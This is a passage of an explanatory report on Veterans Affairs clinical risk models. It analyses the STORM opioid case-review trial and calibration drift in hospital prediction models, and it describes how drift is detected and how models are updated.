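| Suicide-related event | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.05) |
| Case review completed | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.1 (3.6 to 7.2) |
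| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

Patients under the mandate also received more of the recommended safety measures, about one extra for every two patients.

The combined result for all adverse events is weak evidence about overdoses, because more than half of the patients with an event had a fall. For opioid overdoses alone, the interval ranges from a reduction of about a fifth to an increase of nearly three quarters.

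The combined rate is uncertain because a table in the paper gives 11.5% for both groups instead of 12.2%. The event counts beside it fit neither rate, but they would fit a sample of about 65,000 patients. AHRQ PSNet describes preliminary results from 64,783 patients, so the counts may be left over from an earlier analysis.

### How far to trust the fall in deaths

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists adverse events, case reviews and safety measures as outcomes, but not deaths. Strombotne and colleagues disclose that they added deaths, and no other outcome, after the trial began. Their reason is sound, since VA's records capture nearly every death but miss adverse events treated elsewhere. Still, testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. The interval for deaths corresponds to a p-value of about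 0.007. The strictest common correction for testing eleven outcomes (the nine events, the combined measure and deaths) would require a value below about 0.005, which this result narrowly misses.

The finding also depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher under the mandate. Adjustment should barely change the estimate in an ordinary randomized trial of this size, but there are good reasons why it might in this one. Many patients were already in the risk range on the first day, when no center had the wider mandate, so they all count as comparison patients. Those under the mandate apparently all entered the range later, and someone whose risk has just risen may be in more danger than someone whose risk has been high for years.

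Suppose that 6% of day-one patients die, and that later arrivals die at a rate of 9% without the program and 7% with it. The comparison group has 24,000 day-one patients and 8,000 later arrivals, so 2,160 of them die, or 6.75%. The program group has 12,000 patients, all later arrivals, so 840 die, or 7%. The raw rates make the program look slightly harmful, although it prevented more than a fifth of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in its group.

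The researchers also stopped following comparison patients when their center adopted the wider mandate, so some had less time in which a death would be counted. This too would hide a benefit in the raw figures.

The adjusted result may therefore be closer to the truth than the raw one, but its accuracy depends on how well the statistical model accounts for time. The model makes a large difference for suicide-related events, whose odds under the mandate were 39% higher before adjustment and 41% lower after it.

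A simpler check would use only patients who entered the risk range between February 12 and April 8, 2019. Half of the centers had the wider mandate by then, and every patient could have been followed for the full 127 days before the other half switched. If the program reduces deaths, the raw death rate in this window should be lower at the centers with the wider mandate, but the smaller sample would make the estimate less precise. Strombotne and colleagues reran their analysis on subsets of months and called the results "directionally similar", but that description doesn't show how large or certain the effect was in each subset.

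The low review rate is the strongest reason to doubt the size of the effect. An odds ratio of 0.78 implies that the mandate reduced the share of patients who died from about 8.7% to 6.9%, preventing around 200 deaths. But it raised the share of patients reviewed by only 26 percentage points. If the reviews produced the whole benefit, every 100 extra reviews prevented about seven deaths, when fewer than nine of those 100 patients would otherwise have died. A review of opioid treatment is unlikely to prevent four fifths of all deaths, particularly when nearly one patient in five has heart failure and about one in fifteen has cancer that has spread.

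Reviewers may have chosen the patients most likely to die, which would make the figure less extreme. The "very high" label may also have changed how clinicians treated patients who never had a formal review. Or the true effect may be near the smallest in the interval, an odds ratio of 0.94, in which case each extra review would have cut a patient's risk of death by about a quarter, a large but more believable effect.

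### Whether better recording hid a fall in adverse events

Adverse events did not fall, which is odd if the program saved lives. Strombotne and colleagues suggest that patients whose cases are reviewed may see VA doctors more often, and that those doctors then record events that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients have 150 events and VA records 80% of them, or 120. If the program prevents 20 events but closer contact with patients raises the recorded share to 92%, VA again records 120 of the remaining 130, and the program appears to have had no effect.

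However, extra recording among the reviewed patients is unlikely to have hidden a fall as large as the one in deaths, because the mandate led to reviews for only about a quarter of the patients. To hide a 22% fall in events across the whole group, VA would normally have to miss about half of all events, then record every one among the patients reviewed because of the mandate. Extra recording could more easily have hidden a fall of 5% or 10%. Alternatively, the program may have prevented deaths from illnesses outside the nine categories. Strombotne and colleagues did not separate deaths by cause, so their results cannot show whether it did.

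VA could test the recording explanation by counting events in data that do not depend on its own doctors, such as insurance claims from outside hospitals. It could also check whether patients under the mandate had more appointments. If they did not, closer contact is unlikely to explain the result.

### Why most patients went without a review

VA's centers reviewed a much larger share of their patients when they had fewer to review. Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, found that the median center had reviewed 71% of its top 1% in the summer of 2018, when the typical center had only about 18 patients to review. The wider mandate added patients down to the top 5%, and Strombotne and colleagues say this strained clinicians at many centers. The 71% and the later rate of about 30% cover different periods and groups, so they are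 not strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that VA lowered the threshold faster than its staff could absorb the work.

VA also tested whether the threat of closer supervision would help. A random half of the centers received a version of the 2018 order warning that any center with a review rate below 97% after six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside support. The other half received the order without the warning. Rogal and colleagues found no difference in completion between the groups. *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) followed patients for longer and found that those at centers without the warning were more likely to get a review. Adverse events and deaths did not differ between the groups.

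Minegishi and colleagues did not expect this result. An overseer can't assume that a target and a warning will get the work done, though it would be unwise to conclude that supervision backfires. In Rogal and colleagues' survey, centers that monitored their own progress and adjusted their methods had completion rates about 40% higher than others. This is only a correlation, and well-run centers may both monitor themselves and complete more reviews. Only 13% of the centers reported any effort to involve patients.

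### Patients on long-term opioids

In a second analysis of the trial, the mandate made patients less likely to stop getting opioids, even though a high score could prompt a worried clinician to stop prescribing them. Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, studied 10,685 patients on long-term opioid therapy, of whom 29.1% stopped getting opioids. The mandate reduced the chance of stopping by 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 7.0 to 15.3) and the chance of dying by 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.6).

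This is the best evidence that the program did not, on the whole, lead prescribers to take patients off their medication. A team that includes a pain or addiction specialist may give a prescriber the confidence to continue. But the effects are again surprisingly large. If these patients were reviewed about as often as patients in the whole trial, more than four in ten of the extra reviews would have had to prevent a discontinuation.

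The lower death rate among long-term patients does not replicate the main result either, because Li and colleagues, who include Strombotne, analyzed the same trial, with the same random dates and many of the same patients. Any fault in how the first analysis handled time could recur in the second. No independent trial of the mandate appears to have followed.

### Higher mortality after a diagnosis of opioid use disorder

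By contrast, a third analysis, by Auty and colleagues (2023), found higher mortality under the wider mandate. It covered 28,251 patients whom VA doctors diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. Their odds of dying within 90 days of diagnosis were 1.74 times as high at centers with the wider mandate as at centers without it (interval 1.06 to 2.87). Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids* gives the overall death rate as 1.4%. The ratio would then mean that roughly 2% of patients died under the mandate, compared with about 1.1% otherwise.

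Rastegar, a physician, suggests that rapid tapering and too little support for newly diagnosed patients could explain the deaths. The mandate might also have changed who got the diagnosis. Clinicians do not always document the opioid misuse they recognize, according to Psychiatric News' *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (2026). If review teams recorded more of these cases, particularly among the sickest patients, the death rate after diagnosis would rise even if the reviews harmed nobody. Auty and colleagues could test this by comparing the number of new diagnoses and the patients' health at the two groups of centers.

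The most alarming result was for patients who had an opioid prescription in the 90 days before the diagnosis but none in the 90 days after it. Their odds of death were 5.9 times as high under the mandate (interval 1.9 to 18.6). AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023) describes them as patients "whose opioids were discontinued after case review". The analysis doesn't support that description, because it grouped patients by their center's mandate, whether or not a team had reviewed them, and counted prescriptions from the date of diagnosis.

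The researchers also chose this subgroup after the fact and defined it by something that happened after the mandate took effect, so randomization no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If the mandate led clinicians to continue opioids for most patients, those still taken off them may have been unusually ill or unstable. A patient who died a week after the diagnosis would also count as having stopped, because they would have no later prescription.

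The three analyses can all be right, because a review may protect a patient whose treatment continues but endanger one whose treatment ends with a new diagnosis of addiction. An overseer should treat the third analysis as a warning and check what happens to newly diagnosed patients, even though it does not establish that reviews cause deaths.

### When a high score costs a patient pain treatment

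STORM comes with suggested safety measures, and a VA team has to discuss the patients at highest risk, but outside VA a risk score may reach a pharmacist or doctor without any team review. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares STORM with NarxCare, a commercial product that gives patients an overdose risk score from 0 to 999 based on their prescription records. A pharmacist who sees a high score may refuse to fill a prescription, and some doctors have used the underlying records to justify dismissing patients from their practice. By 2023 NarxCare was in use across the United States, but nobody had published a study of its effect on patients' health.

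Cutting a patient's opioids can be dangerous, though researchers disagree about how dangerous. Agnoli and colleagues studied more than 100,000 patients on stable, fairly high doses, Physician's Weekly reports. Patients had 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years after doctors began to reduce the dose, compared with 5.5 otherwise. Doctors often cut the dose because they see signs of trouble, so some of those overdoses might have happened anyway. A study described by The Hospitalist found a much smaller difference among almost 200,000 patients without signs of opioid use disorder. After 11 months, overdoses or suicide events were 0.15 percentage points more common with tapering than with a stable dose, or one extra event for every 670 patients.

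Sabety's study, described in Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?*, gives better evidence about cause and effect. It examined patients who suddenly lost their prescription because the prescriber had left the workforce, which was unrelated to any one patient's condition. Suicide attempts and hospital admissions rose for several months, but overdoses and deaths did not change significantly. The result may not apply to patients who lose opioids because of a risk score. Other doctors may be reluctant to take on someone whose record carries a "very high" risk label, which patients don't get just because their doctor leaves.

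Researchers studying STORM have measured discontinuation, adverse events and deaths. The trial's registered outcomes did not include pain, the ability to work or move about, or how quickly doses fell. A patient who kept a prescription at a third of the old dose could therefore be in severe pain without affecting any of the results. GAO found in 2018 that, before the trial, VA had also not set measures of safety or effectiveness for its regional opioid-tapering programs. A short questionnaire about pain before a case review and three months later would provide much of the missing information.

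### Different outcomes at the same score

STORM does not use race or ethnicity as an input, yet outcomes differ by race and ethnicity among patients with the same score. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* (2023) examined 84,473 patients with estimated risks between 4.20% and 6.09%, just below the wider mandate's threshold. The researchers chose this range because mandatory review, which could have changed outcomes, did not apply to these patients.

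Within six months, Black patients were less likely to have a recorded adverse event than White patients with similar scores. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were less likely to die. Age explains part of the difference in deaths. Among patients under 65, only Hispanic veterans had significantly lower odds of death than White veterans, according to The Incidental Economist's *VHA’s Risk Prediction Model*, a summary from the center that ran the study.

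STORM predicts overdoses and suicide-related events, so a difference in deaths from all causes does not show that its scores are wrong. The difference in adverse events is more relevant, and it suggests that the model overestimates risk for Black veterans relative to White veterans, unless VA's doctors are less likely to record events among Black patients. White veterans more often get care outside VA, where their events may go unrecorded, so the true gap could be wider than the study found.

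If the model does overestimate Black veterans' risk, a single threshold sends them to review at a lower actual risk than White veterans. This helps them if the review team offers naloxone and better pain care, but burdens them if the team takes away a prescription that was working.

VA's own test, on 4.2 million patients, also found that rates of false positives and missed cases differed by race and ethnicity (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*). The test data lacked some of the inputs used in the working version of STORM, so STORM's actual error rates may differ. One remedy VA was considering was to set a separate threshold for each racial group. That would make race part of the decision in STORM, whereas VA removed race from the newest version of its suicide model.

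### What staggered dates offer an overseer

A health system can rarely start a demanding program everywhere at once, and choosing at random which sites go first takes almost no extra effort. In the STORM trial, every center had the wider mandate within 16 months, so VA did not permanently deny the program to anyone. VA still had six months in which it could compare 70 randomly chosen centers that had the program with 70 that did not.

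Researchers can then use difference-in-differences to compare the centers that go first with those still waiting. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only by chance at the start. If managers chose the order, they might begin with the most eager centers or the ones in most trouble.

The researchers had to be involved before the policy existed, because they couldn't have built random assignment into it after the launch. Minegishi, Frakt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized program evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, describe how a joint team helped draft the order, guided it through VA's approval process and included the random assignment in it.

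The STORM trial ran into several of the method's limits. Six months is too short to show whether addiction treatment or a new approach to pain helps patients over years. Centers that were still waiting may have copied the early ones and reviewed more patients ahead of schedule, which would make the program look less effective than it was. The comparison ends once the last group has started, though a health system can continue to learn by randomly withholding a small share of predictions. The trial also tested the wider mandate rather than the model, so VA would have to randomize centers between STORM and a simple rule, such as a high dose plus a past overdose, to find out whether STORM selects patients better.

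VA will have other chances to use this design. MeriTalk reports that the department still uses STORM, and VA will probably refit the model or change the threshold again. It could then randomly assign the dates when centers switch, have the second group switch a year after the first, and register deaths and pain as outcomes before any center switches.

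## Calibration drift in Veterans Affairs hospital models

Hospitals may use a risk model for years after its developers fitted it. VA, for example, kept the same weights in its suicide model from 2017 to 2025. Calibration can drift a long way in that time. Models built on VA hospital records from 2003 overstated patients' risk more and more over the next nine years. They still ranked patients about as well as at the start, so an overseer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the drift.

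### Kidney-injury and mortality models built on 2003 records

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in the hospital. They used data from admissions to VA hospitals nationwide in 2003. Some models were regressions, and others used machine learning methods that can capture more complicated patterns, including a random forest and a neural network. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

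*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models that predicted kidney injury in Veterans Affairs hospital patients. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overpredicted kidney injury as the share of patients who developed it fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or cancer, which probably pushed predictions up while the actual rate was falling.

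The random forest and the neural network overpredicted by a small, stable amount, while the regressions overpredicted more over time. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury. They linked the differences between methods to changes in how strongly each input was related to the outcome.

Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. Again, ranking held steady and calibration worsened with every method. But one penalized regression drifted about as little as the random forest, so the choice between regression and machine learning matters less than the kidney results alone suggest.

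### The calibration intercept and slope

Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in the hospital after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die and 4.1% did, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.73. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the ratio had fallen to 0.37. The AUROC showed no steady decline.

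Two other measures come from a logistic regression of what happened on what the model predicted:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

To check a model's calibration, analysts fit an equation in which the log-odds of the outcome equals a + b × the log-odds of the predicted risk. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). To find the calibration intercept, analysts fix b at 1 and estimate a. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0, and a model that overstates risk on average has a negative intercept. To find the calibration slope, they estimate a and b together and report b, which should be 1.

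For example, a model might give every patient in a group a 10% risk when only 6% have the event. The log-odds of 10% is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) = −2.20, and the log-odds of 6% is ln(0.06 ÷ 0.94) = −2.75. The intercept is the second value minus the first, about −0.55. To correct the model, the hospital can add −0.55 to the log-odds of every prediction. If the same error applies to other patients, a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 20%, and one of 2% becomes about 1.2%.

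The slope measures whether predictions are too spread out. It can't be estimated from this group because everyone in it has the same prediction. With a slope of 0.6 and an a of 0, the model overstates high risks and understates low ones. Patients given an 80% risk have the event about 70% of the time, and patients given a 5% risk have it about 15% of the time.

Both errors can occur together. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked heart arteries that was developed at 18 European and American centers. When researchers tested it in Innsbruck, Austria, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a model with a good intercept and slope can still have errors that are visible only in a plot of predicted against observed risk. Such a plot needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

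Calibration slopes from other hospitals suggest the VA ranking of methods does not hold everywhere. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 on later patients, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no clear rise in calibration error over the years at two hospitals, although the models had overstated risk before the researchers recalibrated them. It is hard to say how common drift is because many studies never check for it. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, notes that earlier research on machine learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration.

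### What drift does to alerts

A model that overstates risk puts too many patients over a fixed threshold. *Calibration* cites a British comparison of two heart disease risk models with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the one that overstated risk selected 206.

The number of alerts may not change when drift begins, though. Suppose a hospital raises an alert when a patient's predicted risk is 10% or more. Of its 10,000 patients, the model gives 5,000 a risk of 2%, 3,000 a risk of 5%, 1,200 a risk of 12% and 800 a risk of 30%, and at first these figures are right. Then treatment improves, and everyone's true risk falls by 0.55 in log-odds. The model's inputs don't change, so its predictions don't either.

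| | Before the change | After it, same model | After it, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Flagged patients who have the event | 384 | 245 | 158 |
| PPV | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 63% | 40% |

The staff get as many alerts as before, but more of them are false. Correcting the model removes 1,200 alerts, all for patients whose true risk is now about 7%, below the hospital's threshold for acting. The correction also lowers sensitivity from 63% to 40%. A hospital that wants to keep catching the cases the corrected model misses will have to lower its threshold and accept the extra work.

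### The Care Assessment Needs score

VA's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score covers more than five million veterans in primary care. It is a logistic regression that estimates each patient's chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the version that VA trained on 2016 records and began using in January 2019. They applied the original weights to records from each December and checked outcomes the following March. They treated the 10% of patients with the highest scores as flagged.

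| Scores from December of | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| PPV | 18% | 18% | 16% | 14% |

The fall in PPV amounted to about 18,000 more false positives. PPV fell because fewer patients went on to have the event; the model's sensitivity was the same at the end as at the start. When a list always holds 10% of patients, its PPV equals sensitivity × base rate ÷ 0.10, so a sensitivity of 0.48 and a base rate of 0.03 give a PPV of about 14%.

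Recalibration would correct the predicted risks but leave the same veterans on the list, because it does not change their ranking. The same is true of any program that flags a fixed share of patients, including VA's suicide outreach. To raise the positive predictive value (PPV), VA would need a model that ranks patients better, or a shorter list.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, which cut hospital admissions and replaced office visits with video calls. But more than half of the fall in PPV was already present in the December 2019 scores. Follow-up for those patients ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to reduce hospital admissions in the United States. Something else probably contributed, perhaps more veterans going to outside hospitals whose admissions were missing from the data.

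The drift also affected a measure that VA uses to judge its own care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Yet among the flagged veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor were admitted within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that a stable figure like this could mislead policymakers. He said health systems should suspend such measures when the model behind them becomes unreliable. He added that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so these visits were not necessarily wasted.

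### Four sources of drift

A model can stay calibrated when its patients change. If more patients have diabetes and the model gives diabetes the right weight, predictions rise along with the true risk. Calibration worsens when the new patients differ in ways that the model leaves out or weights badly. In Davis's thesis, the random forest, the neural network and the penalized regression stayed best calibrated under this kind of change when predicting deaths.

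Better treatment lowers the risk for patients whose records look like those of earlier patients. EuroSCORE drifted while anesthesia, surgery and aftercare were improving. Surgeons may then have become more willing to operate on sicker people, which would have raised the predicted risk even as fewer patients died.

New equipment or coding rules can change an input without any change in the patient. The CAN score counts recent office visits, so a veteran who switches to video appointments may resemble one who needed less care. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Luijken and colleagues found that changes in how staff measured inputs worsened calibration in nine real examples. Even a more careful measurement can worsen calibration, because the model's weights were fitted to the old one. In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues described an extreme case in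 which a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, scanner type, X-ray priority and other respects. Such a model could fail as soon as a hospital replaces its scanners.

Finally, the hospital may change what it counts as an event. At Mass General Brigham, switching from the research definition of sepsis to the quality-reporting definition would immediately cut the observed-to-expected ratio by more than half.

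It helps to know whether such changes moved everyone's risk together or altered the importance of particular inputs. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 study of intensive care units in the Silesia region of Poland, calls these level drift and structural drift. Between 2010 and 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death changed significantly. Even so, a model tested on the last fifth of the period kept a calibration slope near 1, although it overstated the risk of death. The changes in individual associations had partly offset one another, so correcting the intercept would have fixed most of the error.

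### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

Drift can also occur within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems as COVID-19 reached them. It used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
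|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the drop to 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. But alerts rose by 43%, and two weeks later they exceeded 1,500 a day.

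The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the surge may not have been calibration drift in the strict sense. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and their high scores may have been accurate. The alerts could still have done little good, because hospitals had designed their response around antibiotics for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

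A hospital can track its alert count daily because this requires no outcome data. A rise like this one should prompt someone to investigate the cause and, if necessary, switch the alerts off. At Michigan, nurses raised the alarm.

### How to detect drift

The most direct method is to calculate the observed-to-expected ratio over a sliding window of the hospital's most recent patients, dropping the oldest as new ones come in. The size of the window is hard to choose. Suppose that a model predicts a 10% risk and the true rate has fallen to 6%. In a window of 200 patients, the hospital would expect 20 events and see about 12. Chance typically shifts the count by about four, so the hospital could not be sure that anything was wrong. In a window of 2,000, it would expect 200 events and see about 120, with chance variation of about 13. But a hospital with 200 such patients a month would take ten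 months to fill the larger window. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* uses a window of 2,000 patients for a model of COVID-19 deaths, chosen to balance speed and certainty.

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, set limits on how far a figure may stray before someone investigates. If a model accurately predicts 100 events among 1,000 patients a month, the count will almost always fall between about 72 and 128. A month with 60 events would set off an alarm, but one with 80 would not. A cumulative chart can detect repeated months of 80 because it adds up the shortfalls. After four such months, the total would be 80 below the prediction, more than four times the typical chance variation.

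Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt have developed a more elaborate system. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), it compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes become available. Its first part is a dynamic calibration curve, a running estimate of the true risk behind each predicted risk. Each new outcome moves the curve slightly, so it reflects recent patients more than old ones. The second part records how far each prediction lies from the curve. It repeatedly splits the recent record into an older and a newer stretch, and raises an alarm when the errors in the newer stretch are larger than chance would explain. It also selects patients from after the apparent change, whose records the hospital can use to repair the model.

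In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), the Vanderbilt team applied the detector, which had proved accurate on simulated data, to records of 1.7 million operations at VA facilities. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then ran the detector on the next ten years of records. It led to two updates of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. All three models needed their first update in 2014, only a year after the training data. The readmission model was updated twice in 2020 but not at all from 2021 to 2023, so a fixed annual schedule would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others. This was a test on past records, and the models were not in use with patients.

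### Recalibrating or retraining

The smallest update to a model corrects only the intercept, which changes one number. The next also corrects the slope. Flexible recalibration adjusts the whole calibration curve, and full retraining re-estimates every weight. Each successive method can fix more kinds of error but needs more data, and a model retrained on too little data may do worse than the old one.

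The Vanderbilt team therefore uses a statistical test that compares updated versions with the current model and favors the smallest change that improves predictions. In the surgery study, the test could keep the current model or choose among the three kinds of recalibration. These updates kept the calibration of the death and pneumonia models stable and restored the readmission model's calibration and accuracy. But the readmission model's sensitivity fell below its starting level. Readmissions had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations, and the researchers kept the same risk threshold, so the result resembles the made-up hospital whose corrected model flagged fewer patients.

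Researchers differ over how to schedule model updates. Davis and colleagues recommended in 2017 that updates respond to rapid drift instead of coming only once or twice a year. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration performed best and depended least on the choice of update interval and data window. A hospital can combine the two approaches by recalibrating often, which takes little effort, and retraining only when a drift detector or a poor calibration slope shows that recalibration is not enough. VA has followed a yearly schedule for the model it uses to compare death rates between its hospitals, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*.

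Automatic recalibration can conceal a fault. If a software update drops a laboratory result for a third of patients, recalibration can correct the average prediction while the predictions for those patients stay wrong. Someone should look for the cause of the drift before accepting the correction. If events have become rarer because staff are treating the patients the model flags, the model may not need correction.

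### Outcomes that take months to confirm

All these detectors depend on data about what happened to the patients. A hospital can usually tell within days whether someone had sepsis, and within a few weeks whether a surgical patient came back. For suicide, researchers need death records, and those available for the 2025 study of VA's outreach ran only through 2021.

Nationally, delays in the data are a bigger obstacle to detecting calibration drift than the number of suicides. If a model predicted 224 suicides a month among VA patients when 179 occurred, the gap would be about three times the typical chance variation, and VA could detect it in one month's data. But if those data took 18 months to arrive, staff would already have worked through 18 monthly lists. A single facility, with about 15 suicides a year, would need more than a decade of data to detect the same percentage error.

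Incomplete records can also produce a false alarm. If only 60% of the deaths from last spring are in the database, a perfectly calibrated model will have an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.6 for those months. Analysts should leave out any month whose records are not yet complete, even though this lengthens the delay.

In the meantime, VA could track suicide attempts, despite the gaps in its records of them. Parikh recommends watching the inputs too, such as the share of patients with missing laboratory results or the number of video visits. This can reveal a broken data feed within a day, but not a change in how the inputs relate to patients' outcomes. EuroSCORE's average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while deaths were falling, so anyone watching only its predictions would have concluded that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous.

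### Calibration by group

Updating a model can worsen its calibration for a minority. For example, a hospital's model might predict a 10% risk for each of 9,100 men and 900 women, when the true risk has fallen to 8% for the men but is still 10% for the women. Together they have 818 events, or 8.2%, so the hospital lowers every prediction to 8.2%. The men's predictions are now nearly right, but the women's, which were correct before, are too low.

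The VA surgery study had a similar imbalance, with 91% of the operations on men. Davis and colleagues found that the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating helped men more, so the gap did not narrow as it had in the original model. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients over the ten years, and updating improved it for both groups without closing the gap. The effects differed by model and measure. For readmission, updating returned the accuracy gap between men and women to about its original size.

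Checking each group separately is the obvious remedy, but collecting enough data on small groups takes longer. Even among 1.7 million operations, there were too few patients to study any racial group other than Black and White veterans.

### Calibration against the wrong outcome

Separate checks for each group also fail if the model predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used score that selected patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients got lower scores. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the finding that correcting this would have raised the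 share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score could have passed every test described above. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved it, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it well. A drift detector using cost data would have raised no alert for years. The error appeared only when the researchers compared patients' scores with how ill they were. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. They also developed a fairer version, which shows that the developers could change the outcome the model predicted.

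VA's CAN score has a milder form of this weakness, since admission to a hospital depends on access as well as illness. Some veterans who needed a hospital bed in 2020 probably stayed home because they feared infection or because the hospital had postponed their care. In the data, the model appears to have overstated their risk. Recalibrating on that year's records would have lowered the predicted risk for people who were as sick as before. VA could check for this by comparing CAN scores with deaths alone, which do not depend on whether a hospital had room.

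## How successful interventions distort measured accuracy

A model can also appear to lose accuracy because staff act on its predictions. Suppose an alert warns of sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never develops sepsis. The records then contain an alert without sepsis, which counts as a false alarm. Researchers call such treatment a confounding medical intervention. The more events staff prevent, the less accurate the model looks, so a hospital might switch off a model that is helping its patients.

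### A model that seemed to fail without changing

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem with a published hospital model. They kept the model's predictions but changed the patients' records. If the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated, they added a treatment with a chosen probability. If that patient had later had the event, they erased the event with a second probability, which represented how well the treatment worked.

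As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing. Treatment had prevented most events among high-scoring patients, so the remaining events were mainly among low-scoring patients, and the model seemed to rank patients backward. No real treatment works every time, but a moderately effective one can also distort the figures.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would have the event, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 100 flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 events.

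| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have the event | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 60 | 80 |
| Unflagged patients who have the event | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The program has cut the number of events from 60 to 40, but the measured PPV has halved. The records would look the same if the treatment did nothing and the model had caught only 20 of 40 events. An overseer who sees only alerts and outcomes can't tell a successful program from a poor model.

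### Correcting the figures

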